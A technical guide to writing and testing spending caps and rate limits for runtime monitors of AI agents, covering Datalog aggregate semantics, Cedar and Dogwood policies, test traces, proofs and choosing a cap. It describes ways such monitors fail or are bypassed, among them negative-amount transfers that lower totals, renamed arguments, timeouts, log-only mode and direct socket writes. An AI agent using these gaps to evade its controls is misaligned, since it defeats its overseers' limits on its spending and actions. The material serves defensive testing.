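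The language has no sum operator, so a rule adds up payments by going through the accounts in a fixed order. Let `sent` hold the total that one account paid another, and let the order be S, A, B, C:

```
inflow(y, x, 0)     :- account(y), first(x).
inflow(y, x, m)     :- first(x), exposed(x), sent(x, y, m).
inflow(y, x, n)     :- inflow(y, w, n), nextAccount(w, x).
inflow(y, x, n + m) :- inflow(y, w, n), nextAccount(w, x),
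                       exposed(x), sent(x, y, m).
exposed(y)          :- inflow(y, _, n), n > 500.
```

`inflow(y, x, n)` means that y received at least n from exposed accounts up to and including x in the list. For C, the final values are 0 at S, 200 at A and 550 at B. Cuenca Grau and colleagues use rules of the same shape to work out who will repeat a message on a social network if each person repeats it only after enough of the people they follow have.

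An ordinary Datalog engine would also run these rules, but it would store every partial sum, whereas Limit Datalog keeps only one. The third rule carries a total forward without adding anything, so at B the ordinary engine would store 0, 200, 350 and 550 for C. With 20 exposed senders, there could be 2²⁰ partial sums, or about a million.

Refunds no longer cause a contradiction here, but they now have no effect. With $520 from S and −$100 from A, the fourth rule gives B a total of 420, while the third carries the 520 forward. B keeps the higher total and stays exposed. That may be acceptable for a cautious rule, as long as its author knows that it adds up payments and ignores refunds.

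Even with these declarations, multiplication makes the language undecidable, because rules could then encode equations that no general method can solve. Cuenca Grau and colleagues restore decidability by requiring that at most one factor in a product be a value that the current layer is still deriving. A rule may multiply a growing total by an exchange rate from a table, but not by another growing total. The cost of checking a fact then depends on what else the rules contain. With the rules fixed and the data growing:

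| Fragment, all with limited multiplication | Difficulty of checking a fact |
|---|---|
| no negation | coNP-complete |
| stratified negation | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| stable programs | P-complete, as for ordinary Datalog |

The first two classes have no known polynomial-time method. In a stable program, the amount by which one value raises another never shrinks as evaluation continues, so if values raise each other in a loop, an engine can set them to ∞ instead of following the loop forever. Without stability, a loop that looks endless can still stop, for example because a separate limit of 5 eventually caps the values. Stability is hard to check directly, so Cuenca Grau and colleagues also define a stricter condition that a compiler can test one rule at a time. They argue that all their example tasks can be written to meet it.

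### One seminar, several answers

Researchers have proposed several ways to give meaning to rules outside these safe classes. Liu and Stoller introduce the problem with the rule that Tom will attend a seminar if at least 20 people attend. Suppose 19 others are coming. If Tom attends, the total is 20 and the rule supports his attendance, but if he stays away, the total is 19 and the rule doesn't require him to come.

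The condition is monotone, so Ross and Sagiv's least model applies, and in it Tom stays away. Other readings differ because they make different assumptions about facts that the rules don't settle. Liu and Stoller let rule writers declare these assumptions for each relation. If a relation is declared certain, any fact the rules don't derive is false. Otherwise it is uncertain, and its facts can also be undefined. An uncertain relation can be declared complete, meaning the rules list every way for a fact to be true. A complete relation can also be declared closed, meaning a fact is false if it could be true only by supporting itself.

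Each set of declarations has two kinds of result. The founded semantics gives one answer in which facts can be true, false or undefined. The constraint semantics tries both true and false for each undefined fact and keeps every combination that satisfies the rules.

| Declaration | Founded semantics | Constraint semantics | Older reading it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | Tom stays away | Tom stays away | stratified |
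| uncertain, not complete | undefined | two answers | first-order logic (constraint only) |
| complete, not closed | undefined | two answers | Kripke-Kleene and supported models |
| complete and closed | Tom stays away | Tom stays away | well-founded and stable models |

The last row contains the two most common readings in logic programming. The well-founded model is a single result that may leave some facts undefined. A program can have one, several or no stable models, each of which makes every fact either true or false.

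Pelov and colleagues reach the well-founded answer by narrowing two estimates. The lower estimate contains the 19 people who will certainly attend, and the upper one also contains Tom, who might. They recompute the upper estimate by starting from the 19 and adding only people the rule could bring in. Tom would need a twentieth person, so he drops out and the two estimates match. For monotone rules, the most precise version of their well-founded semantics always gives the least fixpoint.

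But "well-founded" and "stable" each have more than one meaning when rules use aggregates. Kemp and Stuckey's 1991 version of the well-founded semantics evaluates an aggregate only when every fact it might count is known to be true or false. Tom's own attendance is not known, so it stays undefined. Their version of stable models treats a count like a negated condition and accepts both answers. Ross and Sagiv point out that the same definitions give unwanted results for company control when companies own shares in each other.

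A problem similar to the seminar example can arise in a monitor. Suppose a deletion needs three approvals, a review bot approves any deletion that has at least three, and two people have approved. In the least model, the bot does not approve. But a system that can return either of two acceptable answers could return the one in which the bot's approval is the third and so meets the bot's own condition for approving. The deletion would then go ahead. Leaving the bot's own approval out of the count removes the ambiguity under all these readings.

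### Where monotonicity fails

Without monotonicity, the disagreements are harder to avoid. Liu and Stoller discuss a rule that makes p true for a if p is true for exactly one thing. Kemp and Stuckey's semantics gives two models, an empty one and one where p is true for a. Faber, Pfeifer and Leone's 2011 semantics gives only the empty one.

Rewording a rule in a way that looks harmless can change its meaning. For example, one rule makes p true for 1 if the count of p is at least 0, which every count is. A second version names the count y and then tests whether y is at least 0. In Faber and colleagues' semantics, the first version has a model and the second has none. In a semantics that Gelfond and Zhang published in 2019, neither version has a model. Liu and Stoller's constraint semantics gives both versions the same model, but their founded semantics leaves the second undefined under its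 default declarations. The exposure rule could be written either way, as `sum ... > 500` or as `t = sum ..., t > 500`. An engine that accepts both forms can more easily recognise the direct comparison as monotone.

Negative amounts can also make an answer less precise than it should be. In another of Liu and Stoller's examples, the values 1 and −1 count only if a certain condition holds, and that condition is undefined. Either both count or neither does, so the sum is always 0 and the comparison "sum ≥ 0" should be true. Pelov and colleagues' semantics leaves the comparison undefined because it also allows for the impossible case where only −1 counts. A payment and its reversal in the same disputed batch would have the same effect. Liu and Stoller can derive the correct answer by checking every possible combination, but the straightforward method takes exponential time. Their faster approximation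 also leaves the comparison undefined.

Results can also depend on the software. Liu and Stoller ran company control on their own programs and on versions of XSB, Clingo and DLV available in 2020, and all gave the same answers. The standard release of DLV rejected the recursive sum, so they used a special version. For a game with a non-monotone rule that counts losing positions, XSB gave wrong results on some inputs when queried for all positions at once, but correct results when queried for each position separately.

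### Writing caps that stay monotone

For a monitor, the simplest way to avoid these disputes is to write a cap as a prohibition that applies once a total exceeds a limit. To block payments to exposed accounts, the rule is:

```
deny(x) :- pending(x), recipient(x, y), exposed(y).
```

More exposed accounts can only lead to more denials. The equivalent permission is not safe inside the recursion:

```
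allow(x) :- pending(x), recipient(x, y), inflow(y, t), t <= 500.
```

B's inflow of $300 in the first sweep would produce a permission that would remain even after the total rose to $550. A permission rule that depends on a low total belongs in a higher layer, where it can use `!exposed(y)`.

The monitor also has to wait for the fixpoint when the rule is a prohibition. A denial is final as soon as the engine derives it, but the absence of a denial is inconclusive until the last sweep. If a time limit stops the engine after the first sweep, it has not yet derived that B is exposed, and the payment would go through. A monitor that runs out of time should therefore refuse the call. It should also refuse if the engine reports a denial as undefined, since a program that checks only for true denials would allow the call.

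An engine that rejects recursion through a sum can still apply the exposure rule if a script repeats it. Each run reads the accounts exposed so far as recorded facts:

```
exposedNew(y) :- exposedOld(y).
exposedNew(y) :- account(y),
                 t = sum m : { exposedOld(x), paid(i, x, y, m) }, t > 500.
```

The sum now reads only `exposedOld`, so Soufflé accepts the rules. The script copies the result into `exposedOld` and runs the rules again until nothing changes. Every run except the last exposes at least one more account, so with S exposed at the start, n accounts need at most n runs. The trace needs four runs. If no amounts are negative, the result is the least model that Ross and Sagiv define. If the data included a refund, the first rule would keep B exposed after its total had fallen to $420, so the script should check for negative amounts before it starts.

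This method does not help if the sum depends on which requests are allowed, for example when only allowed payments can expose an account. One more exposed account could then lead to a refusal, which would remove a payment from another account's total. Such a policy requires deciding the requests in time order and saving each verdict before deciding the next.

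## Testing a counting rule before relying on it

A rule can have the right unit, window and comparison and still stop nothing because no program applies it. In Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a chapter of its tutorial on agent governance, the policy file sets `max_tool_calls: 3`, but the evaluator that applies the file's other rules does not enforce this limit. The application has to read the number and keep its own count. A developer who copies the policy file but not the counting code will have no limit and get no error message about it.

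The tutorial's sample code adds one to the count for each task on a list and stops at three. This limits tool calls only if each task needs exactly one call. If the agent makes ten calls for a single task, the code still counts one.

Microsoft also describes a token bucket, which starts with three tokens, uses one per call and regains one each second. It can refuse calls, but only if the application checks it before each one. Because the tokens refill, an agent can make three calls at once and then one every second, or up to 63 in the first minute.

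Enforcement can be tested by replacing the real tool with a stand-in that records every call it receives. If the limit is one and two calls are sent, the stand-in should receive exactly one. The monitor's log can't show this on its own, because a monitor in log-only mode records a refusal but still lets the call through. The test should also check that the first call gets through, because AgentCore refuses anything that no rule permits. A gateway with a `forbid` rule and no `permit` rule would refuse both calls and still pass a test that checked only for refusals.

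The test needs repeating for every route to the tool. According to AWS, temporal policies do not control requests from a gateway to an agent runtime in a different AWS account or region. Enforcement also fails if the gateway's role lacks permission to obtain the token that links a session's requests. AWS doesn't specify whether requests then go through, but the two-call test would show whether they do. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that in FORGE, code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses the monitor.

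### Nine short traces

Once the limit is known to block something, short traces can show whether it blocks the right calls. The tests below use the $1,000 cap, with refused and failed attempts included. Each starts with a new user and an empty history. The amounts differ so that one fault doesn't hide another, except in the test for equal amounts.

| Test | Requests, in order | Expected verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
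|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | $400, $600 | allow both | `>=` in place of `>`, or an event counted twice |
| One over | $400, $601 | refuse the $601 | the sum leaves out the pending call |
| Equal amounts | $400, $400, $400 | refuse the third | the sum merges equal amounts |
| Edge of a closed nine-minute window | $600 at minute 0, $500 at minute 9 | refuse the $500 | the window excludes events exactly nine minutes old |
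| Overlapping calls | $400, $401 and $402 together | allow two, refuse one | the rule sums completed calls, or two servers read the same total |
| Failed call | $600, which the bank rejects, then $500 | refuse the $500 | failed attempts don't count |
| Refund | $700, −$200, $400 | refuse the $400 | negative amounts lower the total |
| Empty history | $1,001 | refuse | the rule doesn't apply without an earlier total |
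| New session | $600, then $500 in a new session | refuse, if the cap is per user | a new session resets the total |

Some of these verdicts depend on how the limit is written. A budget that counts only allowed transfers should let the $500 through once the bank confirms that the failed $600 never moved. If refunds are meant to restore the budget, the $400 should pass at a total of $900. A per-session cap should allow the $500 in the new session. Testers who write down the expected verdicts before running the tests are less likely to accept whatever the monitor does as intended.

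The refund test also covers an attack. Suppose an agent requests a transfer of −$5,000. The bank rejects it, but if the rule sums attempts, the total drops by $5,000 and the agent can spend that much more. Refusing negative transfers in a separate rule doesn't help, because refused attempts also enter the sum. Either the sum has to exclude negative amounts, as in `sum m : { transfer(x, m, _), m > 0 }`, or the system has to reject them before recording the request.

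For the overlapping calls, the stand-in tool should wait several seconds before it responds, so that all three requests arrive before any finishes. A race between servers may occur only occasionally. If it occurs once in 100 attempts, 300 repetitions have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. In a system with several agents, the three requests should also come from separate sub-agents, because a rule that reads only each agent's own history would allow them all.

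It is hard to send a request exactly at the window's edge on a live gateway that records time in nanoseconds. An offline test can supply exact timestamps, and a live test can send the second request a few seconds before the edge in one run and a few seconds after it in another. A request for $500 at minute 10 should pass. If it doesn't, old events are not leaving the window.

A good way to check the tests is to break the rule on purpose. Changing `>` to `>=` in the Dogwood cap should make the first test fail, and removing the time point should make the third fail. If a deliberate fault changes no verdict, the test set needs another trace.

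### What can be proved in advance

A proof can cover every trace, while tests cover only the traces somebody thought of. Much of the proving is automatic for plain Cedar policies. AWS runs its Cedar Analysis tool while customers write their policies. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, says NVIDIA's sandbox for agents is adopting Cedar partly because policy comparison is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine, for example, whether an edited policy allows anything the old one refused.

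Such a comparison searches for a single request where two policies give different decisions. A Cedar request has a fixed set of fields, which keeps the search manageable. For a spending cap, the search must also cover the history, which can contain any number of events with any amounts.

Dogwood passes the result of a temporal condition to Cedar as an extra field, but this does not restore the analysis. An analyser given only that field would treat it as an unknown true or false value. It could not use the fact that a total above $1,000 is also above $500, so it could report a difference between two policies that always give the same verdict. Palumbo and colleagues note that offline checks for Datalog are not always complete when the rules are fully recursive.

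A script can still check every small case. This Python function computes the correct verdicts when all attempts count:

```
def verdicts(amounts, cap):
    total, result = 0, []
    for m in amounts:
        total += m
        result.append(total <= cap)
    return result
```

With the cap set to $3 in both the function and the rule, a test can try every sequence of four requests for whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $4. There are 256 of these, and each also covers the shorter sequences at its start. Any disagreement between the function and the rule gives a short example of the fault. To cover a window, the test can also vary the gap between requests from zero to three whole minutes, which makes 16,384 traces. Small cases miss faults that need large numbers, such as a total in cents that exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit number can hold.

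Recorded traces complement these artificial ones because they contain sequences that agents actually produced. But they rarely stop exactly at a limit, and they can't show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal it never received.

Rules about history can also have full proofs if each action changes a well-defined state. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor attaches sensitivity labels to files and to the agent's working memory, and updates them after each action. Its policies are programs in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, so a policy's author can prove, for example, that it never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The monitor runs the same definition that the proof covers, with no translation step in between.

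Tether tracks labels, not totals, but a similar argument works for a budget that counts only allowed transfers. Let s be the amount spent, starting at 0. The monitor allows a transfer of m only if m is positive and s + m ≤ 1,000, and then adds m to s. A refused transfer leaves s unchanged. No step can take s above 1,000, so the cap holds for a trace of any length. Sistla and colleagues prove that refusals likewise leave Tether's labels unchanged.

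The proof would cover the monitor's own figure, which can differ from the amount that left the bank account. It assumes that every transfer passes through the monitor, that the tool reports amounts correctly, and that the monitor checks and updates s in one step. The enforcement and overlapping-call tests are still needed to check those assumptions.

### Rules that a model translates

Many limits begin as sentences in a policy document, and a language model can turn them into rules. AWS's tool for this splits the document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't enforce, translates the rest using the agent's list of tools and arguments, and runs Dogwood's checker on the result. If the checker rejects a rule, the model tries again with the error messages, for a limited number of rounds.

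One of AWS's examples caps the amount transferred in any 12 hours at $50,000. The original sentence doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts as "transferred". The model's rule sums requests, so failed attempts count. AWS advises authors to state their choice in the document. A rule that summed responses could also have passed the checker, which tests only grammar and names, but the failed-call test would distinguish the two rules.

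The list of rules that the tool leaves untranslated deserves as much attention as the translations. One example from AWS is a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's concurrent sessions. The rule is clear, but the tool can't translate it because AgentCore's temporal policies count within one session. A company that installs the translated rules without reading this list has a written limit that nothing enforces, as with `max_tool_calls`.

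FORGE can also use an ordinary language model to translate policies into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They recommend checking for coverage (each relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule) and faithfulness (the text justifies each rule). A coverage check should reveal a missing $1,000 cap, and a faithfulness check should flag a $500 cap that isn't in the text. A `>=` in place of `>` is easier to miss, because the rule clearly comes from the right sentence.

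Neither AWS's article nor the main results in Palumbo and colleagues' paper include an error rate for the translator used, for counting rules or any others. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, average task success rose with translated rules in force, from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. This is indirect evidence that the rules seldom blocked legitimate work, but the airline rules printed in the paper contain no counts or sums.

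A team can measure its own error rate by running every translated rule on the nine traces, but it needs a fair number of rules. If 30 translations contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Translating the same sentence twice, independently, and comparing the verdicts on the small cases is an easy way to find ambiguous wording. The two readings of "transferred" will give the same verdicts unless those cases include failed calls.

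### Choosing the cap in a log-only trial

A rule that passes all these tests can still set its cap too high or too low. Log-only mode helps to find a better number because it shows which calls a cap would have refused, without blocking them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends such a trial before enforcement to avoid unintended denials. AWS also allows log-only mode for a single policy, so a new cap can be tested while the existing rules remain in force. Switching a whole production engine to log-only mode would disable those rules as well, and AWS advises against it.

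A policy that has been proved safe still needs testing, because the proof doesn't show how much legitimate work the policy blocks. Sistla and colleagues report that Tether stopped every attack within its scope in two sets of tests, but also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. One cause is that Tether is designed to be cautious, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats data as having passed between them even if none did.

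For a spending cap, the most useful record is the highest total in each run. Only the first call that takes a run's total over the proposed cap is reliable evidence, because an enforced cap would have refused that call and the agent might then have stopped. Someone also has to check what the agent bought in the runs with the highest totals. Otherwise, if an agent malfunctions during the trial, its spending will look normal.

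Suppose a trial covers 1,000 harmless runs, and reviewing a wrongly refused run costs $20 of staff time. Assume also that a hijacked agent steals the full amount of the cap:

| Cap | Harmless runs refused | Review cost | Total cost with 1 hijack in 10,000 runs | Total cost with 1 hijack in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | $800 | $900 | $1,800 |
| $1,500 | 12 | $240 | $390 | $1,740 |
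| $2,000 | 5 | $100 | $300 | $2,100 |
| $3,000 | 1 | $20 | $320 | $3,020 |

The cheapest cap is $2,000 if hijacks are rare and $1,500 if they are ten times as common. Nobody will know the true rate, but the owner can calculate the rate at which the cheaper cap changes. Raising the cap from $1,500 to $2,000 saves seven reviews, worth $140, but adds $500 to the loss from each hijack. The higher cap is therefore cheaper if there are fewer than 0.28 hijacks per 1,000 runs, or about one in 3,600.

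These figures are averages, so the owner shouldn't use them to justify a cap above the largest single loss they could bear. The counts at the high end are also uncertain. Five refusals in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true rate of about two to 12 per 1,000. A trial in a quiet month may miss the large payments of a busy one. If refusals are expensive, letting a person approve the few large runs may be better than raising the cap for every run.

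In AgentCore, switching the policy from log-only to enforcement probably counts as a policy update, which would reset every session's total to zero.

### Conditions for the event log

A correct rule with a sensible cap still depends on the record it reads. According to InfoQ, AWS intends Dogwood's open-source interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production use. The project's repository lists what a dependable deployment needs, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names, durable storage and separation between customers. Anyone who builds a monitor around the interpreter has to provide these and can test them with the same $1,000 cap:

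| Condition | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamps | with a nine-minute window, send $600 with the agent's clock an hour slow, correct the clock, then send $500 | the $500 passes |
| Authenticated events | let the agent's software submit a false approval | the log accepts it |
| Consistent names | rename the tool's `amount` argument, then send $1,001 | the $1,001 passes |
| Durable storage | send $600, restart the monitor, then send $500 | the $500 passes |
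| Separation between customers | send $600 for one customer, then $500 for another with the same session ID | the monitor refuses the $500 |

The repository also calls for a record of every decision and a policy on how long to keep the history, since tool calls can contain sensitive data. These aims can conflict because a 24-hour cap needs 24 hours of events, and deleting them sooner lowers the total. The monitor can often keep the time, user and amount of each transfer and delete the rest, such as the message sent with a payment.

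The consistent-names test is worth repeating whenever a tool changes. A developer who renames `amount` to `amount_usd` may not know about the spending rule, and if there are then no values to sum, the cap stops working as soon as the change is released.
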